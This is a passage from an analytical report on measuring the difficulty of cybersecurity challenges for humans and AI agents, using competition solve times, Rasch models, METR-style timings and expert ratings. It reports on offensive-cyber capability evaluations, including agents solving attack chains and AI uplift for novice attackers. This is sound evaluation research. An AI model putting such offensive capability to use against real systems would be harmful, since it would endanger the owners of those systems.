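| Hack The Box, Cyber Apocalypse 2024 | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest solve among the eight teams that finished everything |
| SekaiCTF, 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements, less each challenge's release time |
| GlacierCTF 2023 | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements, less the start of the event |
| HKCERT CTF | 2 | Over 500 | Estimates from the organisers' messages |

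The times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, a 747-fold range. Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks so that the times rise fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Using these times was an improvement on organisers' labels.

The first solve times were not all obtained in the same way. For Hack The Box, any of the other 4,485 teams may have solved a given challenge before the eight finishers did, so the recorded time is an upper limit on the true first solve time. The two HKCERT times are guesses based on the organisers' announcements. For one challenge, the organisers announced 32 minutes into the event that ten teams had already solved it, so Zhang and colleagues recorded 32 minutes. For the other, the announcement came after 4 hours 52 minutes. A second batch of challenges had opened at the four-hour mark, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that this challenge was in it because the organisers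 had labelled it easy. They therefore recorded 52 minutes. If the challenge was in the first batch, its time should be more than five times as long.

### The fastest of many attempts

Even a perfectly recorded first solve time is biased, because it is the fastest of many attempts and gets shorter as more teams enter.

Suppose 100 teams start a challenge together and their solving times are lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Let the standard deviation be 1 in natural-log units, so that about two-thirds of teams finish within a factor of 2.7 of the median. If F(t) is the share of teams that need no longer than t, the chance that none of n teams has finished by time t is (1 − F(t))^n. The median first solve is the time at which that chance is one half:

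F(t) = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

With 100 teams, F(t) is 0.69%. In a normal distribution, 0.69% of cases lie more than 2.46 standard deviations below the mean, so the median first solve is about 12 times (e^2.46) faster than the median team's solve. With 1,000 teams, F(t) is 0.069%, which corresponds to 3.20 standard deviations below the mean, and the first solve is about 24 times faster.

A first solve time of one hour therefore suggests that the median team would need 12 hours if 100 teams took part, but 24 hours if 1,000 did. First solve times from events of different sizes are not comparable without a correction, and the correction depends on how much teams vary:

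| Teams | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 times faster | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 12 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 24 | 121 |

The spread of solving times matters even more than the number of teams, and we can't infer it from a first solve time. The spread probably also differs between challenges. When the solution depends on a single insight, a few teams may finish very early and most very late.

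If every team tried every Cybench challenge at its event, a standard deviation of 1 gives a factor of about 23 for GlacierCTF's 831 teams and 37 for Hack The Box's 4,493. The two differ by a factor of 1.6, which is small next to a 747-fold range but enough to reorder neighbouring tasks. The factor of 37 would not be quite right either, because the Hack The Box times come from eight teams selected for having finished every challenge.

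Chance adds further error. In the example with 100 teams, 95% of first solves would be between 6 and 32 times faster than the median team, so a first solve time of nine hours is compatible with a median of about 54 to 290 hours. Two equally hard challenges in the same event could easily have first solve times that differ by a factor of two.

If the full log of solves is available, the time at which 1% of the teams had solved the challenge is a better measure than the time of the first solve. It corresponds to the first solve among 100 teams and the tenth among 1,000, so the size of the event has little effect on it, and the tenth solve is much less sensitive to luck than the first.

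### Elapsed time and working time

First-solve time runs from the challenge's release, whether or not anyone is working on it. If a lone competitor spends an hour on one challenge and then an hour on another released at the same time, the log will show one hour for the first and two for the second. A pair who split the challenges would record one hour for each.

Irregular lists several other distortions. Teams choose which challenges to try first based on the points available and their own specialities, and a team in a distant time zone may be asleep when the event opens. Some solutions also need hours of computation after the team has worked them out. These delays make a challenge look harder than it is, while having several people work on it together makes it look easier. Cybench's longest time, nearly 25 hours, may include a night's sleep or half a dozen people working at once, so we can't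 say whether it overstates or understates the effort.

Human times taken from competition records can be implausible. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent with recorded human times on 54 challenges in five difficulty levels. The human times total 9 days 20 hours for the "very easy" challenges and 3 hours 5 minutes for the "insane" ones. The paper does not give the number of challenges at each level, but even if 50 were very easy, they would average 4.7 hours each, longer than all the insane ones took together. Either the labels are badly wrong or the times include a great deal besides work on the challenges. The agent's reported 799-fold speed advantage on very easy challenges depends on these times.

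Hack The Box uses a better measure, which Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*. The company starts the clock when a participant first downloads the files or starts the challenge's server, stops it when they submit the correct flag, and takes the median time across participants. This removes the bias from late starts and from using the fastest of many participants, but the times still include breaks and work on other challenges. Participants who never finish presumably have no recorded time, so the median for a very hard challenge covers only the small, strong minority of those who tried it and succeeded.

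Events also attract people of different skill levels. A challenge that takes school pupils a median of one hour is much easier than one that takes professionals the same time, but solve times and solve counts don't show this difference.

Cheating can inflate solve counts, because a team that receives a flag from a friend counts as a solver. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of six years of picoCTF data, reports that leaked solutions used to show up as late clusters of solves among lower-ranked teams. Leaks of this kind raise the solve count but do not change the first solve time, so it is useful to look at both.

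Checking any of this requires the original log, and many logs disappear when a competition's website closes. Even for the recent events in Cybench, Zhang and colleagues had to copy timestamps by hand from a scoreboard and the organisers' chat servers.

### Fitting a Rasch model to a scoreboard

A competition's results are already close to a response matrix, with teams as rows and challenges as columns. Fitting a Rasch model to this matrix doesn't require timestamps, so it avoids the problems with elapsed time.

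Difficulty estimates from competition records are also more precise because many teams compete. If 1,000 teams of similar ability try a challenge and 10% solve it, the standard error of its difficulty is about 0.1 logits, compared with 0.3 or more for eleven agents making four attempts each. Precision falls quickly for the hardest challenges, with the standard error rising to about 0.45 if five of the 1,000 teams solve the challenge and about 1 if only one does.

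The difficulty lies in the empty cells. An ordinary scoreboard lists only solves, but a team without a solve may have worked on the challenge for ten hours or never looked at it. A fit needs to distinguish these cases, as in this invented example:

| | Challenge 1 | Challenge 2 | Challenge 3 | Challenge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | Solved | Solved | Solved | Opened |
| Team B | Solved | Solved | Opened | Never opened |
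| Team C | Solved | Opened | Never opened | Never opened |

The evaluator would enter 1 if a team solved a task and 0 if it opened the task but did not solve it, and would leave the entry blank if the team never opened it. Some platforms log downloads and server starts, which show which teams opened each task. Wrong submissions are weaker evidence of this, because a team can work for hours without submitting anything.

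A difficulty estimate can change greatly depending on whether teams that never opened a challenge count as failures. Suppose 100 teams, all with ability θ = 0, enter an event, 20 of them open a certain challenge, and 10 solve it. If we count the other 90 teams as failures, the success rate is 10% and the difficulty is 2.2. If we count only the 20 teams that opened it, the success rate is 50% and the difficulty is 0. The second figure is probably too low, because teams tend to open the challenges they expect to solve. If the 80 teams that didn't open it would have done no better than the 20 that did, the true difficulty lies between the two figures, and an evaluator could report that range.

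Sometimes organisers prevent attempts by locking challenges. Kearns and colleagues explain that only 11 challenges were open at the start of picoCTF 2019, and solving them unlocked others in chains up to nine levels deep. A team stuck on the third level of a chain could not try the fourth. Counting locked challenges as failures would make those near the end of a chain look harder, regardless of their content.

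Putting two events on the same scale requires anchors, which are challenges or teams common to both. Competitions almost never repeat a challenge, and teams that enter both events are poor anchors because their members change. One competitor told Petrov and Volkov that he played for "a couple of internationally-ranked teams".

No one appears to have published an IRT fit to the results of a human CTF competition. The nearest work is on written tests. Poulsen, Herman and colleagues used IRT to evaluate the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory, a test of what students understand after an introductory course, and found it valid and reliable. However, it covers concepts, and a student could do well on it without being able to solve a CTF challenge. *Effectiveness of CTF education* (Meinsma, Barjas and colleagues, 2022) is closer in format because it treats each challenge in a Jeopardy competition as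 an exam question with a right or wrong answer.

Small datasets may explain part of the gap. *Smart Environment for Adaptive Learning of Cybersecurity Skills* (2023), which describes a system that picks each student's next exercise, says that limited data makes it harder to find statistical patterns in hands-on training. Its records are more detailed than a scoreboard, though. They include the commands a student typed, the time each phase took and whether the student displayed the solution, so an analyst could tell a real attempt from a blank and a solve from a copied answer. Large public competitions have thousands of teams but little record of what each one tried. Until somebody fits a model to one of these competitions, we do not know whether a single ability per team describes human CTF results well, or how far Rasch difficulties would differ from simple solve counts.

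### Contests between people and agents

Since 2025, some competitions have let agents enter alongside people. Both attempt the same challenges in the same week, before anyone has published solutions. An evaluator can put the results for people and agents in one response matrix and test each challenge for differential item functioning.

Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, ran two such contests with Hack The Box in March 2025. The first, AI vs. Humans, gave 403 registered teams 48 hours to solve 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges. The organisers used their own agent to gauge difficulty and wanted agents to solve about half the challenges. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents entered solved 19. The best of them came 20th. The challenges were therefore too easy to yield useful difficulty figures for agents.

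The second contest was an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse 2025, with 62 challenges and 8,129 teams. This one was hard enough, and shows what can go wrong when agents serve as anchors:

| Agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse | Implied extra difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 | 3.7 logits |
| Palisade's Claude Code agent | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 | 5.4 logits |
| Palisade's React&Plan agent | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 | 4.2 logits |

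The last column gives the fall in each agent's log-odds of success, calculated as if all the challenges in an event were equally hard. Each figure has a standard error of about one logit, so the column alone would not prove that the falls differ between agents. But Petrov and Volkov report that about two-thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges required the agent to communicate with another machine, which Palisade's scaffolds were not built to do. Part of the extra difficulty for Palisade's agents therefore came from their scaffolds.

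Contest records can also be unclear about how autonomous the agents were. Petrov and Volkov describe the agents in AI vs. Humans as fully autonomous, but *CAI* (2025), the developers' account of their entry, describes a mostly autonomous set-up with minimal human supervision. An agent's rank also depends on when it is recorded. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who built CAI, give its peak position in Cyber Apocalypse as 22nd, while the final table lists it as 859th. Both can be true, since a fast agent may rank high early and then run out of challenges it can solve. Only the final record is useful for estimating difficulty.

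The campus competition's organisers ran twelve agents, combining four scaffolds with three Claude models, on the challenges that the student teams faced over 24 hours. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge, with a higher spending limit each time. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Four agents share each model, so the twelve are not independent solvers. An agent's time is the sum of its running times on successive challenges, while a team's time includes meals and sleep, and its members work in parallel. Solve rates from this event are therefore safer to compare than times.

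### When competitors use AI themselves

The student teams in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* had access to an AI assistant that offered the same models the agents used, so the event compared agents with people who had AI help. It is becoming normal for human competition records to reflect such help, whether or not the organisers intend it.

In picoCTF, the median first solve time for hard challenges was between 40 and 340 minutes in every year from 2021 to 2025, but Kearns and colleagues report that it fell to 5 minutes in 2026. The solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% to more than 18%, equivalent to a drop in difficulty of about 1.2 logits, and all of the top fifty teams solved every challenge.

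Kearns and colleagues consider AI the most plausible main cause, although the platform does not record which tools people use. They argue that the challenges were as complex as in earlier years, and that the solves came within minutes of the opening and from the strongest teams, which is not the usual pattern of a leak. The argument is persuasive, but it depends on the organisers' judgement that the challenges had not become easier. The results alone cannot show whether the challenges were easier or the solvers stronger, and the same problem arises when two laboratories share neither tasks nor agents. Running one unchanged agent, without internet access, on the hard challenges of both 2025 and 2026 would independently test whether the challenges had become easier.

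First solve times from before and after this change are not comparable. An evaluator who adds 2026 challenges to Cybench without adjusting their first solve times would place a hard challenge first solved in five minutes among the easiest tasks, even though the same challenge might have taken the best human teams hours five years earlier.

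## Difficulty from timed experts and expert ratings

Competition solve times include time people spend eating and sleeping, and recent ones may depend heavily on help from AI assistants. An evaluator can avoid both problems by hiring people to do a task under controlled conditions and measuring how long they work on it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has done this for a suite of software tasks. It uses the results to calculate an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

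### How METR times people

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR generally gives the people it times the same instructions and tools as the agents, and it asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed the data, report about four attempts per task. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a log scale, so one very slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average. For example, successful times of 1, 2 and 8 hours have a geometric mean of 2.5 hours and an ordinary average of 3.7.

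For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR has no reliable timings and instead uses either an expert's estimate or the time somebody needed when checking that the task worked.

The agents then attempt the tasks, typically eight times each according to a note on modelling assumptions by METR (2026), and METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The equation resembles the 2PL, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty, but the slope varies by agent rather than by task. Unlike in IRT, the difficulties come entirely from people, so a task recorded at one hour stays at one hour even if every agent fails it.

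### What carries over to security work

Much of this protocol suits security tasks, which mostly have automatic graders. METR's suite includes some security tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the length range that mattered most for the leading models at the time, and that most of them were CTF challenges or machine-learning tasks. AISI and the research group Lyptus Research have also timed people on security tasks, and their results are in the section on forecasts.

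METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task than a professional doing similar work in their own job. This applies more to a defender repairing software they work on every day than to an attacker, who usually starts without inside knowledge. The same protocol could therefore overstate how long audit-and-repair tasks take humans while getting exploit tasks about right.

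Differences in speciality cause more trouble. Suppose a cryptographer needs 1 hour for a cipher challenge and 9 hours for a web challenge, and a web specialist needs the reverse. If both attempt both challenges, the geometric mean time for each challenge is 3 hours. If the evaluator assigns each person the challenge in their speciality, both challenges take 1 hour, and if the evaluator swaps the assignments, both take 9. Both people are security professionals, so "expert time" could mean any of the three. Nguyen and Fithian include this kind of problem in their checklist for a valid time horizon, which covers whether human time means the same thing across tasks. They assume that it does for METR's suite and do not test it.

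Security experts are also expensive. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a recruitment page for a Stanford study of expert hackers, offers $2,000 for about ten hours of work. At that rate, four 20-hour attempts at each of 30 tasks would cost $480,000, and some would fail.

### Errors in the timings

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (29 November 2026), tested how much errors in the human times matter. METR's calculation treats each human time as exact. The reanalysis accounted for failed attempts, tasks timed only a few times, and tasks whose times were only estimated.

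Discarding failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 2 and 3 hours, and two give up after 8 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.4 hours. But the other two people would have needed more than 8 hours each, so the geometric mean for all four is at least 4.4 hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. The effect could well be larger for security tasks, where a person who misses the one crucial insight may never finish.

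Individual times are also imprecise. In the reanalysis, shifting all the human times by the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that factor is one standard deviation and times are lognormal, a task recorded at 4 hours has a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 9 hours when the time comes from four successes, and about 47 minutes to 20 hours when it comes from one.

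Data on human completion times are weakest for long tasks. Most of the tasks behind METR's original horizons took its contractors eight hours or less, according to a progress report by METR (2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that there are few very long tasks and that their times are more often guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide partly because the model was close to solving every task in the suite. METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best models are more likely to fail at these longer tasks, but the human times are even harder to measure.

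The last error comes from timing people of different skill on different tasks. Evaluators have good reason to give the hardest tasks to the strongest people, since others would probably fail. Even if tasks are assigned at random, discarding failed attempts has a similar effect, as it does on Hack The Box's median times. Either way, a ten-hour time on a hard task may come from a much stronger solver than a one-hour time on an easy task.

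### Why trends are sturdier than levels

ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, even though the horizons themselves moved a lot. The reason is that a doubling time depends only on the ratio between horizons. If every human time is too short by the same factor, correcting it multiplies every horizon by that factor and leaves the ratios unchanged:

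| (invented figures) | Model 1's horizon | Model 2's horizon, a year later | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1 hour | 8 hours | 4 months |
| All tasks really take 2.3 times as long | 2.3 hours | 18.4 hours | 4 months |
| Only the long tasks take twice as long | 1 hour | 16 hours | 3 months |

Random errors in the human times have little effect on either figure, since overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. Including the uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

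An error that grows with task length does change the trend, as in the table's last row. Failed attempts could have caused such an error, because people presumably fail more often on long tasks, but allowing for them still moved doubling times by less than 10%. Another possible cause is that stronger people attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data needed to do so. If the bias exists, the long tasks are longer, and horizons are growing faster, than METR estimated.

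The trend also depends on what counts as success. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% threshold with people's own success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. An agent's horizon is then the longest task on which it is still more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Part of the faster growth arises because the agent and human success curves fall at similar rates, so a small rise in the agent's curve moves their crossing point a long way. The measure also depends on why METR's contractors failed, since someone who gave up early lowers the human curve as much as someone who could never have solved the task.

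A claim such as "agents can now do a day of expert work" therefore needs much more accurate timings than a claim about how fast agents are improving. A 2.3-fold error is about 1.2 doublings. At AISI's estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, that shifts the estimated date at which agents reach a given level by nearly six months.

### How skill and AI help change difficulty

A randomised trial at the research institute RAND shows how much the choice of participants matters. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. They ranged from novices to technical people, some with a security background, but were below the level of expert attackers. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants had eight hours to work on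 challenges that included three complete attack chains.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster.

Most of these differences were not statistically significant. If half the sample were novices, about 39 had AI and about 39 did not, and the standard error of the difference in their completion rates could be as high as 11 points. Chance could then plausibly produce a gain of 18 points. The speed-ups also compare only people who finished. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have failed, their times lowered the measured speed-up.

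The pattern by skill is still plausible. *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, from Help Net Security, describes a competition in which teams with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The advantage was greatest on medium-difficulty challenges. The teams were not randomly assigned, so those with AI may have differed in other ways. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, where AI gave them basic skills or the motivation to carry on. Both sources suggest that how much AI help eases a task varies by task and by person.

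The trial shows only that the harder chains take people like these more than eight hours, even with a 2025 chatbot. That was a poor guide to their difficulty for agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and a little human help when a process hung. One model also exploited progress that a different model had left on the target system. Resetting the environment between runs keeps such progress from making the task easier for the next solver.

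Evaluators will find it increasingly hard to time people without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports that many more software developers declined to join METR's latest productivity study because they did not want to work without AI. Those who still agree may not be typical. METR had also cut the study's pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably affected who took part.

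Allowing AI creates a different problem, because the human time then depends on the model. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers were randomly assigned a model and spent eight hours making a training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Refusals also matter in security work. Half of the RAND participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. An evaluator who times people with AI help would have to record the exact model and its safety settings, and repeat the timings when either changes.

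### Scoring the obstacles instead

Experts can rate a task's difficulty without anyone attempting it. The simplest ratings are tier labels, which AISI uses for a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The label doesn't show whether the tasks GPT-5.5 failed were harder than the others in that tier.

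In SOLVE, a scoring system from Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), a rater scores four components of a challenge's difficulty from 0 to 10: how hard it is to understand the code, to find the vulnerability and to develop a working exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires. A formula combines these scores into a total close to the highest of the four. A challenge with a total below 4 should suit a newcomer, 4 to 6.9 an experienced researcher, and 7 to 8.9 an expert. Challenges that score 9 or above require the field's top skills.

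SOLVE requires a rater who knows the vulnerability and the intended solution, so it cannot be used to score a search for unknown flaws. Its first version also excludes challenges where the solver cannot see the code.

Irregular checked SOLVE against the 16 DownUnderCTF challenges from the previous section. On logarithmic scales, the score accounted for 83% of the variation in the number of teams that solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in first solve time. These figures are high, given that the two competition measures accounted for only 88% of each other's variation. But with 16 challenges, the 83% has a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 94%, and Irregular chose challenges with a wide range of difficulty, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Irregular also ran this check after the competition, and scoring new challenges before an event would be a stricter test. Irregular considers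 SOLVE about as good a predictor as the challenge authors' own labels, with the advantage that it shows where the difficulty lies.

A newer version, described in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, covers whole operations. It scores six capabilities, which include reconnaissance, avoiding detection and planning, through 21 sub-capabilities. Raters score each step of an operation separately, and the formula combines n step scores s₁ to sₙ with a planning score:

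Total = planning / 5 + ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

Because of the exponentials, the hardest step counts most, but many easy steps can add up to a much higher score. Ten steps that each score 3.0 come to 5.3 before planning is added. In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step espionage operation, the hardest step scores only 3.4, in the easy band. The whole operation scores 5.4, in the medium band, and 0.8 of that comes from planning. The weights are Irregular's best judgement. In a Rasch model, each extra logit of difficulty reduces the odds of success by the same factor, but nobody has yet shown that each extra point on Irregular's scale has a similarly constant effect on success rates.

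Both systems depend on raters agreeing. Irregular acknowledges that experts may score the same challenge differently. For SOLVE+, it provides written descriptions of what each score means and has a colleague review the scores, but it gives no figure for agreement in either system. Even moderate disagreement could put a challenge in the wrong band. If raters' scores scatter around a challenge's true value with a standard deviation of one point, about 31% of raters would put a challenge that belongs at 6.5 into the hard band. Having several experts score the same challenges independently would measure the scatter and take far less effort than timing anyone.

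Irregular originally presented SOLVE as a measure of the challenge itself, regardless of whether a person or an AI was solving it, but warned that difficulty might differ between the two. SOLVE+ explicitly rates difficulty for people, because difficulty for models is "a less established concept".

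## Difficulty from agents' own results

Expert timings and ratings show how hard a task is for people. An evaluator can estimate how hard it is for agents by running a range of them on the task and fitting a model to the outcomes. This requires no human solvers, but the estimate holds only for the agents tested and the test conditions.

### A Rasch scale for CWE-bench

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues at Collinear AI provide the fullest example for security tasks. Eleven agents made four attempts at each of CWE-bench's 250 audit-and-repair tasks, for a total of 11,000 attempts. Based on the average costs they report, the attempts cost about $19,600 in total, including about $3,900 for GPT-6 Astra and $40 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They fitted a Rasch model to the number of successes by each agent on each task, with the average ability set to zero, and refitted it to 300 resampled datasets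 to obtain uncertainty intervals.

They sort the agents into three tiers and give each tier's predicted success on the task of median difficulty. The last column converts that prediction into logits:

| Tier | Agents | Predicted success on the median task | Ability relative to that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra | 77% | +1.2 |
| Middle | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 61% | +0.4 |
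| Lower | GLM 5.3, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4, Qwen 3.8 Max | 42% | −0.3 |

Under the model, a top-tier agent's odds of success on any given task are about 4.6 times those of a lower-tier agent. The intervals for the four top agents overlap, so the fit does not establish an order among them. These agents passed 66% of their attempts overall, less than the 77% predicted for the median task, because some very hard tasks lower the average.

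The model places 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that it predicts a success rate below one half on each. The 95% interval is 48 to 78 tasks, or roughly a fifth to a third of the benchmark.

The difficulty of the 20 tasks that no agent solved is much less certain. If all 44 attempts at a task were independent, a task less than about 3.2 logits harder than the median would have under a 5% chance of going unsolved. This gives a lower bound of about 3.2 logits. If repeated attempts by the same agent always had the same outcome, there would be only eleven independent failures, and the bound would drop to about 1.7 logits. A top-tier agent would solve a task about 12% of the time at the first bound and about 38% of the time at the second. Resampling attempts can't reveal this uncertainty, because every resample of 44 failures also contains 44 failures. Gonzalez-Pumariega and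 colleagues do not specify whether they resampled attempts, tasks or both.

The 100 public tasks and the 150 private ones gave similar results. The average agent scored 0.7 percentage points higher on the public set, and the two rankings correlate at 0.82. Some agents' scores differed more between the sets. Gemini 4 Argon led the public set with 67.8% but scored 63.2% on the private one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tied at 67.0% on the private set. Hy4 Preview scored 52.0% on the public set and 44.2% on the private one. With sets of this size, the difference between an agent's two scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could explain all these gaps.

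### Is one ability enough?

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did not compare their fit with a model that gives each agent several abilities. Their results by class of weakness hint at several abilities, but they mix differences in task difficulty with changes in the agents' order. Tasks on authentication and on trust boundaries were hard for all agents, with the average agent passing about 46% of attempts, compared with 55% overall. A model with a single ability can explain this by giving those tasks higher difficulties, but it cannot explain a real change in the agents' order from one class to another. The leaders do change by class, as the section on IRT described, and by programming language, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on C/C++, JavaScript/TypeScript and Java, and Muse Wonder ahead on Go. Much of the change by class and by language could be chance.

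Repeated attempts provide clearer evidence against the model. Under a binomial Rasch model, two agents of nearly equal ability should have mixed outcomes (some passes and some failures) on about the same number of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had mixed outcomes on 66 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 44. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra is more consistent than Opus, and a single ability parameter cannot represent that difference. The misfit matters for predicting whether a second attempt will help, but matters little for ranking agents.

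Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released the records of all 4,400 attempts on the public tasks, so outsiders can examine the fit. A test for separate specialities would still have little statistical power, because each class of weakness has only 4 to 16 public tasks.

### What small response matrices can estimate

Two older security benchmarks also have public response matrices. The Cybench matrix covers the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested on the benchmark's 40 challenges in 2024. Each cell holds the share of a challenge's subtasks that the model solved, so an evaluator must convert these shares into successes and failures before fitting an ordinary Rasch model. Average scores range from 7% for Llama 3 70B to 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

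Stanford AIMS Lab's page *NYU CTF Bench* presents the matrix for that benchmark, a collection of challenges from a student competition. The matrix has 15 leaderboard entries and 400 items, each marked as solved or unsolved. *CyberEvolver*, a 2026 paper on agents that improve their own scaffolds, describes the benchmark as having 200 challenges, so anyone combining the two sources would have to match the challenges individually.

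Panels of this size measure agents' ability much more precisely than tasks' difficulty. If the chance of success is typically 20%, one attempt at each of 40 tasks gives an agent's ability a standard error of about 0.4 logits, while the difficulty of a task attempted once by each of eight agents has a standard error of about 0.9. With eight agents, the odds of success on two tasks must differ almost twelvefold to show reliably which is harder. With 15 agents, a sixfold difference is enough. Such data can sort tasks into rough bands, but they can't reliably rank tasks of similar difficulty or estimate a separate discrimination parameter for each task.

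The panel's range of ability matters as well as its size. Sun and colleagues chose 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, so that both easy and hard questions would have some models near their level. They ran each model up to 32 times on each question. The CWE-bench panel has a similar number of models, but all of them are recent and strong, so its results give less information about how the easiest tasks differ in difficulty.

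Pooling public results has not yet solved the shortage of data. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combines 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks, but only about a hundred are from Cybench, covering 15 tasks and eight agents. It takes those records from Liu and colleagues, who left out the challenges that no model solved, which probably explains why so many Cybench tasks are missing.

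### How test conditions change difficulty

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* cautions that a task's fitted difficulty can also reflect how strict the grader is, flaws that make the task infeasible, and how familiar the models are with the task. Fitted ability can likewise reflect the quality of the scaffold and its tools. A difficulty estimate based on agents' results therefore needs a description of the test conditions.

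Evaluators have run Cybench under many protocols. *CT0* (2026), from a developer of cybersecurity models, uses two. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a paper on the costs of security agents, uses another, and so does *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model.

| Source | Tasks | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| *CT0*, older protocol | 33 challenges | Flag found in any of three attempts |
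| *CT0*, newer protocol | 171 subtasks of 40 challenges | One attempt per subtask |
| *Beyond Success Rate* | 39 challenges | Average of three runs, each with up to three flag submissions |
| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | 40 challenges | Flag found in any of ten attempts |

The scoring rule alone can change a challenge's apparent difficulty by several logits. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, and attempts are independent. Its chance of solving the challenge at least once is 66% in three attempts and 97% in ten. An evaluator who treated those figures as single-attempt success rates would underestimate the difficulty by 1.5 logits with three attempts and by 4.4 with ten.

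Scaffolds also have a large effect. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) tested one mid-range model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. The best two scaffolds solved 15 each and the worst solved 7, a difference of about 1.1 logits if we treat the challenges as equally hard. The counts may be slightly off, because the text lists twelve challenges as solved by a scaffold for which the results table shows ten. The worst scaffold also stopped each run at $10 or 100 turns, so its result reflects a tighter budget as well as a different design.

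Time limits can affect some tasks more than others. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues stopped each run at the time estimate listed for that challenge, so an underestimate gives agents less time and makes the challenge look harder. CWE-bench gives agents one hour for every task and grades whatever repairs they have made by then, which makes tasks that require a long search look harder. Token budgets have a similar effect, as AISI's results in the first section showed.

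Refusals distort difficulty most for strong agents. Suppose a model refuses a third of all attempts, whatever the task, and the evaluator scores refusals as failures:

| Chance of success when the agent tries | Recorded success rate | Apparent increase in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.4 logits |
| 60% | 40% | 0.8 logits |
| 95% | 63% | 2.4 logits |

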